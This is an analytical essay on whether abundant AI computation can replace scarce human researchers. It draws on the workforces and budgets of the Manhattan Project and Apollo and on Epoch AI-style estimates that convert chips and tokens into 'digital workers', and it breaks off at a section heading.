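# Can abundant computation substitute for scarce human researchers in large engineering programmes?

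## The argument that computation can replace researchers

Large engineering programmes such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo have depended on gathering many skilled people, who are scarce and take decades to raise and educate. In recent years, some AI developers, economists and philosophers have argued that this scarcity is ending, because computers can now do research and factories can make more computers. On this view, a government or company with a hard technical goal will buy computing power instead of having to find experts.

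In its strongest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The supply of skilled people limits progress on hard technical goals.
2. AI systems can do the thinking those people do, or soon will.
3. Chips, and the efficiency with which AI uses them, multiply far faster than trained people.
4. Money spent on computing power therefore buys the missing researchers, in whatever number the goal requires.

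Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, makes a version of this argument for the whole economy. Labour limits growth, and nobody can double the human population every year, but companies can double their stock of AI chips. If AI could fully substitute for workers, the workforce could grow about as fast as the stock of chips. Epoch AI sets this condition itself and says that current systems do not meet it.

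*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the fullest statement of this argument. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold, so the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year. Over ten years, 4% growth would make the human research workforce about 50% larger, while 2.5-fold growth would multiply the computing power by about 10,000. In their model, a 600-fold rise in total research effort over a decade would produce a century's worth of technological progress in that decade. However, most of the 25-fold growth comes from better software, and only a small part from more chips. This growth also matters little for research until AI can do a large share of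 what researchers do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is fairly likely to happen within a decade or two.

The best-known description of the idea comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks readers to picture 50 million of them. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, suggested in *Abundant Intelligence* (2025) that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI might work out how to cure cancer.

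### What the money buys

AI developers call computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or money spent on chips. They use it in two main ways. One is training, in which a program makes a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time, so that the model's output comes closer to what the developers want. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the result as the product of one straightforward step, repeated on an amount of compute that is hard to imagine.

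Inference is the running of a model that already exists. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses 100 billion to 600 billion arithmetic operations per token. The group also estimates that inference used about 44% of OpenAI's compute at the time, with training and experiments using the rest.

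This division explains much of the argument's appeal. Training a second physicist takes a university as long as training the first and costs about as much, whereas a developer can copy a trained model for almost nothing and then pay only for inference. The developer can also reuse its training chips to run the copies. Amodei expects the chips used to train one such model to run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

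An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as code or search and choosing each action after reading the result of the last. This makes it more useful in research than a model that only answers questions, which would be of limited use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a typical case. A routine software upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave the company's model, Claude, a little text and access to the machines. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

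All the work in that episode was cognitive labour, the thinking part of research and engineering: proposing, designing, calculating, writing and judging. Agents supply this kind of labour. Amodei's geniuses have no bodies, but they can operate laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people what to do.

### What "substitute" can mean

Claims about replacing researchers are hard to assess because they can refer to replacing a task, a person, a team or a whole programme.

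Computation can most easily replace researchers on individual tasks, where estimates of the labour saved can be enormous. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein shapes, as a billion years of PhD time done in one year. Blekhman quotes this remark in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* to dispute the conclusions people draw from it. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about ten million working researchers in the world, so a billion years of research time would equal a century of work by all of them. Biology did not advance by a century in that year. The figure makes sense only as an estimate of how long it would have taken to work out the protein structures by older laboratory methods, and biologists still had all their other tasks to do.

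A person's job includes deciding which task comes next. Anthropic describes how its staff make broader decisions as they gain experience. New employees do tasks such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced staff take on a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and choose the method themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. In mid-2026 the company placed Claude around the middle of this range, able to find a method once given a goal but still well behind people at choosing goals. OpenAI's account from September 2026 is similar. Fortune (2026) reported that agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours, and that high-level research planning made up a minimal share of the work that researchers handed over.

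An agent at that level lets each researcher direct far more work, which may be very valuable, but the programme still needs the researcher. A researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI work that matches one human researcher's output, is therefore meaningful only for tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI attaches this condition to its estimate that OpenAI could run about seven million "digital workers".

Replacing a team requires still more, because its members divide up a problem, notice when their results conflict and decide what the others can rely on. Amodei simply assumes, as part of the definition, that the copies can work together as people would. A programme also has suppliers, factories, test sites and political sponsors. Pachocki comes close to claiming substitution on this scale, forecasting that a few people operating a large computer will carry out projects that would once have taken thousands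 of experts. Pachocki presents this as a warning about concentrated power, which is some reason to think the forecast is meant literally.

### Labour and insight

Advocates often conflate the claim that compute will supply more labour of a kind we already know how to use with the claim that it will supply insight, meaning knowledge or an idea that reduces the number of possibilities a search must try. An aircraft programme is short of labour if its engineers know how to calculate the stress on a wing but have ten thousand such calculations to do. If the wings keep breaking and nobody knows why, the programme is short of insight, and more calculations of the wrong quantity will not help.

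Altman made both claims within a few months in 2025. *Three Observations*, from early that year, makes the claim about labour by asking the reader to imagine a million software agents, each of which works like a fairly junior colleague, needs a lot of supervision and "will not have the biggest new ideas". In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that can reach novel insights.

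Amodei's case for faster biology depends on the claim about insight. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique that opens up a field, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the progress in biology. Amodei thinks the rate could rise tenfold or more with many more talented, creative researchers, partly because the same few people tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. But if skill is the reason, a million competent but ordinary biologists might add little, and the AI systems in the data centre would have to match the exceptional ones. Another of Amodei's examples gives more support to the value of ordinary labour. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a component of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes, which a large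 number of patient readers might have noticed sooner.

Anthropic instead argues that insight matters less than people suppose, because ideas that change the whole approach to AI research arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI agents are already good at this. The company borrows Edison's remark about inspiration and perspiration, and says that machines are taking over the perspiration. The argument is persuasive for AI research, where much of this work happens on computers, but much less so for fields where it involves growing cells or casting metal.

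MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason in principle why AI could not surpass the insights of a Ramanujan or an Einstein. Their argument establishes that this is possible, but not how often such insights would come or what they would cost. Spectacular results do not settle the question by themselves either. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, in September 2026 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They used the same broad approach that two mathematicians were already using on closely related problems.

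### What the doubters dispute

Some critics dispute the premise that a shortage of skilled people is what holds science back. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, note that the number of published papers has grown exponentially while, on their reading of the evidence, progress has slowed. If more production has not led to more progress, something else must be the obstacle, and using AI to raise production is like adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

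MacAskill and Moorhouse start from much the same slowdown but draw the opposite conclusion. In almost every field that economists have studied, each further step takes more research effort than the one before, so they argue that science needs much more labour just to maintain its pace. The two readings can both be partly right, but they lead to different advice. An engineering programme can find out which applies more easily than science at large can, because it is building a particular machine and can check what is delaying each part.

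Blekhman's objection is mainly about timing, as the "(yet)" in the title suggests. It rests on the productivity paradox, the period when businesses bought computers but measured productivity hardly moved. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI as a separate species, which is how the image of a country of geniuses presents it. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while remaining tools. Amodei has grown more confident, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors.

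The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, because Amodei also rejects the idea that enough intelligence solves everything at once. More intelligence helps little when something else is the limit, just as more pilots help little when an air force has run out of planes. Amodei's list of limits includes the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, laws and customs, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over longer periods, and much of the disagreement is about how long that will take.

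### From a chip to a finished machine

At least six steps separate buying chips from switching on a new machine. Real projects return to these steps many times, but each has its own inputs and can fail even when the others succeed.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Chips, electricity, a trained model | Researcher-equivalents | The model cannot do the tasks that matter, or needs too many tokens for each |
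| Combination | Many agents | The output of a team | Agents repeat one another's work or spread one another's mistakes |
| Ideas | Cognitive labour, existing knowledge | A theory or design worth trying | There are too many possibilities, and no insight to narrow them |
| Checking | Candidate results | Results that others can build on | Errors get through, or good work waits for an expert |
| Experiment | Designs, instruments, materials, time | Facts that thinking alone could not supply | Cells grow and metals fatigue at their own pace |
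| Construction | A tested design, factories, crews | A working machine | Parts, plants and permits take years, however good the drawings |

Speeding up one step tends to move the delay to the next. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use in a security project, and that the hard part of cyber defence shifted from finding flaws to patching them. Anthropic expects the same shift within the company if Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

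MacAskill and Moorhouse answer worries about slow experiments by arguing that overall technological progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science can advance quickly while particle physics waits for an accelerator. That is a fair reply for the world economy, but it does not help a programme with a fixed goal, where an excellent guidance system cannot make up for a missing engine. Suppose that thinking takes up half of a ten-year programme's critical path, the chain of steps that each wait for the one before. If unlimited free cognitive labour only made the thinking instantaneous, the programme would still take five years. To finish sooner, the agents would have to find a design that needs fewer tests or less building.

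## What the Manhattan Project and Apollo needed people for

The United States built the first atomic bombs in about three years and landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. These are the usual examples of what a government can do by mobilising people. Whether computing power could have replaced those people depends on what work they did. The accounts are detailed enough to show this fairly well for the bomb and more roughly for Apollo.

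### The bomb

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its employment figures from a once-secret personnel history. The project had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944. Turnover was high, averaging 20% a month in construction at Hanford, Washington. As a result, the project hired about 610,000 people in total by the end of 1946, although this figure may count some people twice. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended.

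Very few of the Manhattan Project's workers were scientists. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, barely shows on Wellerstein's graph of contractors' employees, with a couple of thousand people at most. Soldiers worked there too, and *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) reports that about 7,000 people lived and worked there by the end of the war. The laboratory's first leaders had expected to need about 300 research and support staff.

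Most of the others built and ran factories. A bomb needs a metal whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction, which meant either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to separate it using a tiny difference in weight. Reactors at Hanford made the plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down spending up to the end of 1945 as follows.

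| Item | Cost (millions of dollars) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together received about 84% of the Manhattan Project's money. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) rounds this to 80% and contrasts it with the 4% that went to Los Alamos, where most popular accounts are set. It also attributes 73% of the total to "plant", which probably means construction and other large one-off purchases, and the rest to operations.

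In late 1942, the science administrator Vannevar Bush told President Roosevelt to expect the Manhattan Project to cost about $400 million. By the end of 1946, it had cost about $2.2 billion. In *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) attributes the increase to work that proved harder than expected, and adds that secrecy hid the overrun from almost everyone in Congress. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Army's organisation operated in many ways like any other large construction company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone.

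### The Moon landing

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to the reconstruction from NASA's budget documents described in Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* converts this to about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The common figures of around $20 billion are lower because they include the rockets, spacecraft and missions but not facilities and overheads. The rockets cost $9.4 billion and the spacecraft $8.1 billion.

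American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a chapter from a NASA history, reports that NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, while its contractors' staff grew from 36,500 to 376,700 in 1965. Together they make up the roughly 400,000 people whom most accounts credit with the Moon landing. That figure may slightly overstate Apollo's workforce, because the count probably includes people working on other NASA projects. It starts in 1960, and Congress did not fund Apollo until 1961.

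NASA spent 80–90% of its budget on contracts. Its leaders thought hiring everyone directly would be unwise, and the engineers they needed already worked in the aerospace industry and the universities. For the Saturn V rocket, Boeing built the first stage, North American Aviation the second and Douglas Aircraft the third, and IBM supplied the instruments. More than 500 contractors worked on Apollo as a whole. NASA's own scientists and engineers planned the programme, wrote the requirements, awarded the contracts and inspected the results, but with a few exceptions they did not build the flight hardware.

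The two programmes used people differently. Apollo spent about 7% of its money on building facilities, by Dreier's figures, while the Manhattan Project spent 73% on plant. The categories do not match exactly, but that cannot explain so large a difference. The Army was building an industry to produce small amounts of metal, while NASA's contractors were designing, making and testing a small number of very complicated machines. Engineers' thinking must have been a larger share of the cost of Apollo than of the Manhattan Project, though the budgets do not separate a designer's salary from the price of an engine.

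### Who was scarce, and where they came from

The Manhattan District, the Army organisation in charge of the bomb, recorded in its own history of recruitment that it needed every kind of worker, from common labourers to Nobel Prize winners. Chemists, physicists and laboratory technicians were far fewer than workers with ordinary skills but just as hard to find. Scientists often asked for higher salaries than the District thought justified, and it paid them because the project could not succeed otherwise. Atomic Archive notes that Los Alamos still ran short of staff, particularly physicists.

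This supports the idea that a shortage of skilled cognitive labour limited the project, but the District had equal trouble finding skilled manual workers. When ordinary recruiting failed to produce 2,500 more electricians for Hanford and Oak Ridge, the government arranged to borrow them from other employers for 90 days at a time. Late in 1944 the project urgently needed another 190 machinists and toolmakers. Recruiting teams, each made up of an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent, toured the country for a month to find them, with authority to take people from other urgent war work even if the employers protested. Unlimited cognitive labour could have relieved these shortages only by finding a design that needed less wiring or fewer machined parts.

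The Manhattan Project found most of its experts by moving them from other work. According to Atomic Archive, Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 travelling the country to recruit scientists from universities including Princeton, Chicago and Stanford. Several of the leading physicists were refugees from Europe. In *The Manhattan Project*, Gosling (2010) names Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner among those who pressed the American government to act, and Britain later sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site. The Army also searched its own ranks, and by the time of the Hiroshima bombing the Manhattan District had individually selected more than 3,600 soldiers with scientific or technical skills.

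Industry supplied whole organisations. The chemical company DuPont moved many of its senior technical people and supervisors to Hanford, and Tennessee Eastman drew on its existing plant and its parent company, Kodak, to staff Oak Ridge. These people had already built and run chemical plants together, and the companies also brought their working methods and pay scales. Some of the remaining jobs went to trainees, whom the District recruited for the production plants through the same channels as labourers and cafeteria workers.

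The Manhattan Project took almost all its physicists, engineers and toolmakers from universities, companies or other parts of the war effort. A wartime government could order such transfers, but few governments could do so in peacetime. Researcher-equivalents running on chips would have the advantage of adding to the supply of expertise instead of moving it around, provided enough chips were available. However, they would not arrive as an established team, and some productivity is lost when workers are added to a project.

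For Apollo, managers who could coordinate so many contractors were particularly hard to find, and NASA brought some in from the armed forces. NASA's purchasing actions rose from about 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 in 1965. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* describes how Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile programme, set up an office with authority over design, purchasing, testing, manufacturing and operations. Phillips and his colleagues treated cost, schedule and reliability as a single problem. The president had fixed the date, and the astronauts' safety required reliable equipment, so the cost had to rise.

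NASA also needed engineers good enough to judge the contractors' work. When problems appeared in the Saturn V's second stage, Wernher von Braun's team in Alabama began taking every delivered stage completely apart, which nearly stopped production. James Webb, the head of NASA, told them to trust American industry. At the meeting that followed, one of the engineers showed Webb a rag and said this was the sort of thing they found inside. The two sides compromised on a rule that NASA would spend 10% of its funds on keeping its own expertise and checking contractors. Much of this oversight was thinking, but finding problems like the rag required people to inspect the hardware itself.

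### Paying for several answers at once

The Manhattan Project paid for more than one method when its scientists did not know which would work. Oak Ridge had three kinds of plant for separating uranium. K-25, which pumped uranium gas through fine barriers, cost $512 million; Y-12, which used electromagnets, cost $478 million; and S-50, which used heat, cost $16 million. Hanford made plutonium, so the project would still have a fuel if either uranium or plutonium failed. The project also paid for heavy water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for slowing neutrons in the plutonium reactors. Graphite worked, and the project never used heavy water on a large scale.

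The programme spent money to save time by pursuing several methods at once. A slower programme could have tried one method, learned from its failure and moved on to the next. Pursuing several also helped make up for a lack of insight. Better theory might have made some of the plants unnecessary, and theorists' wages would not reflect that saving.

The same policy helped at Los Alamos, where the first plan was a gun that would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer also ran small experiments on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of metal until it can sustain a chain reaction. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium would begin to react too early in a gun, spoiling the explosion. The project expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945, but enough plutonium for several. Los Alamos therefore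 had to make implosion work, and it could do so partly because research on it had already begun.

### Human computers and punched cards

The Manhattan Project's work on implosion required a lot of calculation and was an early case of machinery replacing mental labour. A "computer" was originally a person who calculated by hand. The computing group that Lewis describes at Los Alamos began in spring 1943 with about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists and many with degrees in mathematics or science. It grew to 25 people, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps.

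Mary Frankel, the group's first supervisor, broke each problem into simple parts and wrote out instructions on a form. Five or six people then worked on different parts at the same time, in four-hour shifts, using electromechanical desk calculators. They ran the more important calculations twice to catch errors. Most jobs took from part of a day to a few days.

By late 1943 the group could not keep up. The gun's parts formed awkward shapes as they came together, which made it very hard to calculate how neutrons would spread through them. The laboratory could not simply hire many more computers, because housing on its isolated site was scarce. Dana Mitchell, who was in charge of buying equipment, knew of astronomers at Columbia University who used IBM's punched-card accounting machines for long calculations. Mitchell thought such machines might shorten a calculation from many months to a few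 weeks, and the laboratory ordered three multiplying machines with supporting equipment.

The physicists tested the method on people before the machines arrived. One person only added, another only multiplied, and each passed the result to the next on an index card. Organised like this, the human computers matched the speed predicted for the machines. In April 1944 the physicist Richard Feynman staged a race between the people and the machines. They stayed almost level for two days, until the people began to tire. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, quotes Feynman's later remark that the machines could work three shifts. A large part of the improvement had therefore come from a better division of labour, which needed no new machines. The machines added endurance, and later speed, after Feynman worked out how to run several problems through them in parallel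 using coloured cards.

Simulating an implosion meant following it through many small time steps. For each step, soldiers with technical training passed a deck of cards through about a dozen operations, often intervening by hand. The human computers could not practically have done this work with realistic assumptions about how the materials behaved.

Los Alamos kept a hand-computing group until the mid-1950s, and Lewis argues that many histories are wrong to drop the human computers from the story once the IBM machines appear. The laboratory used the machines almost entirely for implosion, while people went on handling problems from across the laboratory. Machinery completely replaced people in one kind of calculation, but the laboratory did not end up with fewer people calculating. It gained the ability to do calculations that theorists had previously avoided, and these replaced many live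 experiments, as Lewis notes elsewhere.

### What free thinking would have saved

If free and unlimited researchers had done all the thinking at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project would have saved at most about 2% of its $1,890 million cost. The laboratory cost $74 million, or about 4% of the total, but half of that went on plant. The other $37 million or so paid for day-to-day operations, which included many jobs other than research.

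Research also took place outside Los Alamos. Adding the separate budget for research and development and the cost of Clinton Laboratories, a research centre at Oak Ridge, raises the share of total spending to 9%. The plants also needed chemical engineers, draughtsmen and managers, whose pay can't be separated from the cost of the plants in these accounts. If their work made up a tenth of the remaining spending, which is a guess, getting both it and the research for free would have saved only about 18% of the total.

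The same calculation is harder for Apollo. NASA's budget line for facilities operations and overhead came to $2.5 billion, just under 10% of the cost, but most of the engineers worked for contractors. The 4% figure is not a reliable estimate for Apollo, or for a modern programme that consists mainly of design and software.

There is also a serious objection to judging the value of research by its share of the cost. The choice of which plants to build, and whether their product would explode, depended on research at Los Alamos and elsewhere. In 1942 a small group at Berkeley, using a better theory of how neutrons spread, calculated that a bomb would need up to six times as much material as some earlier estimates had suggested. The conference that heard these results concluded that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped to persuade the government to commit itself. Later estimates from Los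 Alamos guided the planning of uranium and plutonium production. Los Alamos received 4% of the budget, but without a working implosion design, the $390 million spent on Hanford, another 21%, would have bought plutonium that nobody could use in a bomb.

Delays also cost money. In a comment on Wellerstein's article on the workforce, the historian Stan Norris gives the project's monthly spending from the official history. It averaged about $78 million in 1944, slightly more than the total cost of Los Alamos up to the end of 1945. Much of this was for construction that would have been necessary anyway, so finishing a month earlier would not have saved the full amount. Even so, research that brought the bomb forward by a few months could have saved enough to pay for the whole laboratory, without counting the value that a wartime government placed on speed.

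Better thinking could also have saved money by removing whole plants from the plan. K-25 and Y-12 each took about a quarter of the budget or more. If physicists had been certain in 1942 that one of them would be enough, the project would have saved several times the cost of Los Alamos. It is hard to say how realistic this is. In 1945 the Army passed partly enriched uranium from one plant to another, so the methods proved useful together. Theory alone also could not have settled every question, since an experiment ruled out the plutonium gun.

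The objection shows that research's share of the cost is a poor measure of how much a programme would lose without any research, but it doesn't show that more research would help greatly. Ashutosh Jogalekar, a chemist, argues in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* that the essential theory of the bomb was complete by about the summer of 1942, and that engineering, chemistry and management dominated after that. This is somewhat overstated, given the trouble with plutonium in 1944, but it fits the uranium bomb better. Los Alamos had found practical ways to calculate the spread of neutrons in the gun by the summer of 1944, about a year before Oak Ridge was due to deliver enough uranium for one weapon. Faster theorists could not have made that bomb ready any sooner unless they had also found a faster way to separate uranium.

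Other countries' efforts offer a rough check. British scientists made important theoretical contributions early in the war, but according to Gosling their country could not spare the resources for a full programme, so they joined the American one. Wellerstein thinks German scientists were not very far from an adequate understanding of the bomb, despite some errors, and that Germany failed mainly because it never moved from laboratory work to industrial production. The Soviet Union is perhaps the most informative case, because its spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project deeply, and its scientists began with some of the American results and the knowledge that a bomb could work. They still did not test one until 1949, and Wellerstein has seen estimates that their programme employed about 600,000 people, close to the American total. The estimates are rough and the two economies were very different,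 but having some of the American results does not seem to have made the Soviet programme small.

### Money without a clear goal

People regularly call for a new Manhattan Project to solve some other problem. In 2025 the White House compared its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, to the original. Energy is one field where the United States has tried spending on a similar scale. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the two programmes with the energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s.

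| Programme | Budget years | Total (2008 dollars) | Average per year | Share of federal spending in peak year | Share of GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 5 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 14 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | 35 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Energy research received more money in total than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and between 1975 and 1980 it matched Apollo's average of $7 billion a year. Most observers regard its results as less successful, though the economy had grown by then, so the effort was relatively smaller, and its funding rose and fell with the price of oil.

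The Congressional Research Service explains the difference partly by urgency. Fear of a German bomb and of Soviet dominance in space made it easy to keep political support, whereas the threat from expensive oil was mainly economic and faded when prices fell. Each of the two earlier programmes also had a single goal, and anyone could tell when it had been reached. Energy research had to produce a variety of technologies, make them profitable and protect the environment, and progress on one aim could set back another.

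The government was also the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, and it would pay almost any price for them. In early 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department nearly unlimited funding for a project they knew almost nothing about. New energy technology, by contrast, had to find private buyers, who could choose oil or coal instead. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large plants that industry considered too risky, but it closed in 1986. The Congressional Research Service attributes its closure to cheaper energy, environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a lack of support from the Reagan administration.

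None of those causes was a shortage of scientists. Three programmes are too few to establish which differences mattered most, and energy technology may have been the harder problem. If so, more research could have helped, for instance by finding a synthetic fuel cheap enough to compete with oil at 1986 prices. But having many more researchers would not have settled which of its aims Congress should give up, or made anyone buy the fuel.

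## How many researchers a given amount of computation supplies

The usual way to estimate how many researchers a set of chips can supply is to divide the amount of text the chips can produce in a day by the amount equivalent to one person's working day. Outsiders can estimate the first number to within a factor of ten or so, but plausible values for the second differ far more widely. Epoch AI published the full calculation for OpenAI in October 2025, and its result of about seven million "digital workers" depends heavily on the value chosen for the second number.

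### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, converting every kind of AI chip into a number of Nvidia's widely used H100s. It estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 480,000 of them for inference.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 480,000 of them would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Chips doing inference run well below full speed, partly because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI gets 5–30% of the rated speed and estimated about 10²⁵ operations a day, or roughly 12% of the maximum.

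Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so the estimate is based on a guess that each token uses 50 billion to 300 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, at about two operations each. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations a day would produce about 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI also estimated GPT-5's daily output from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. If the average message took 4,000 tokens, and OpenAI's software customers added a quarter to the total, GPT-5 was producing about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get a median estimate of 19 trillion.

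It treated Google's reported total of about 35 trillion tokens a day as some support, but this is a weak check because Epoch AI judged in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that a later Google total very likely included tokens the models had read as well as those they had written.

### From tokens to workers

People think at around 380 words a minute, according to Epoch AI. Over eight hours, this comes to about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives nearly 80 million workers, if one token of human thought is worth one token from GPT-5.

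The second method avoids that assumption by comparing finished work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times people on software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program. An eight-hour working day therefore corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output corresponds to the work of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

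An older method compares hardware with the human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a very uncertain estimate, OpenAI's inference chips could match only about 116,000 brains. The table compares the methods on the same basis.

| Method | Tokens per worker per day | Workers | Multiple of the brain-based figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 | 79 million | 680 |
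| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million | 205 |
| Epoch AI's combined median | 2.7 million (implied) | 7 million | 60 |
| METR tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million | 21 |
| Brain's computing power | 164 million (implied) | 116,000 | 1 |

Epoch AI writes that the brain-based figure is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its published numbers give a ratio of about 60, or 70 if the brain-based figure is rounded to 100,000. For the ratio to be 500, Epoch AI's own estimate would have to be at least 50 million workers. Even 60 is too high, because the calculation assumes that the brains work 24 hours a day and the other workers only eight. If both work eight-hour days, the brain-based figure rises to about 350,000 and the ratio falls to 20.

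Epoch AI combined the first two methods because neither suits every task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would spend thinking about it, but needs far more than a person would to debug a program. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, a 750-fold range. Seven million is a reasonable middle value, but a planner who relied on it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

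01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an essay on a personal website, estimates that the entire world's computation could support 6.8 million digital workers. It allows each worker about 2.9 million tokens per working day, almost the same as the rate implied by Epoch AI's median, so the two estimates differ in how much supply they assume. One of the essay's three methods calculates how many workers could be hired with the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay for AI services, whereas Epoch AI counts everything OpenAI's chips can produce, including answers to non-paying users.

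### A worked example

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's agents used about 130 billion output tokens to solve that problem. Converted at the speed of human thinking, that is about 540,000 working days, or 2,200 working years of 250 days each. Converted using METR's tasks, it is between 65 and 650 years.

The estimated cost per year of work varies just as much. OpenAI has not said what its internal model costs to run, but the blogger Simon Willison used the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which works out at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. That is about $3,000 per working year if the years are estimated from thinking speed, or between $10,000 and $100,000 if they are estimated by the METR method.

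These figures count the text the agents wrote, not how much research they did. That text includes every abandoned approach and every message between agents, and a fruitless search can use as many tokens as a successful one. Inefficiency also raises the figures. A less efficient model that needed 260 billion tokens to reach the same proof would appear to have done 4,400 years of work.

The rates have problems too. People's achievements aren't proportional to the speed of their inner speech. METR's tasks are a better guide because they end in a result that someone can check, but they are software tasks. Epoch AI multiplies the tokens for one hour by eight to get a day, and the example above multiplies again by 250 to get a year. But a year of research is very different from 2,000 separate hours of debugging, since researchers spend much of it deciding which problem to work on for the next month.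 The conversion could also err in the other direction, as some problems might defeat any number of ordinary programmers working for 650 years.

Companies' own use of AI is another reason for caution. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Measured by thinking speed, that is equivalent to more than 350,000 extra staff, which is hard to believe. The METR method gives between 11,000 and 106,000, which is at least possible. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, working from OpenAI's own figures, reports that a 40-fold rise in spending on compute only tripled work-hours.

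### How much the agent has to read

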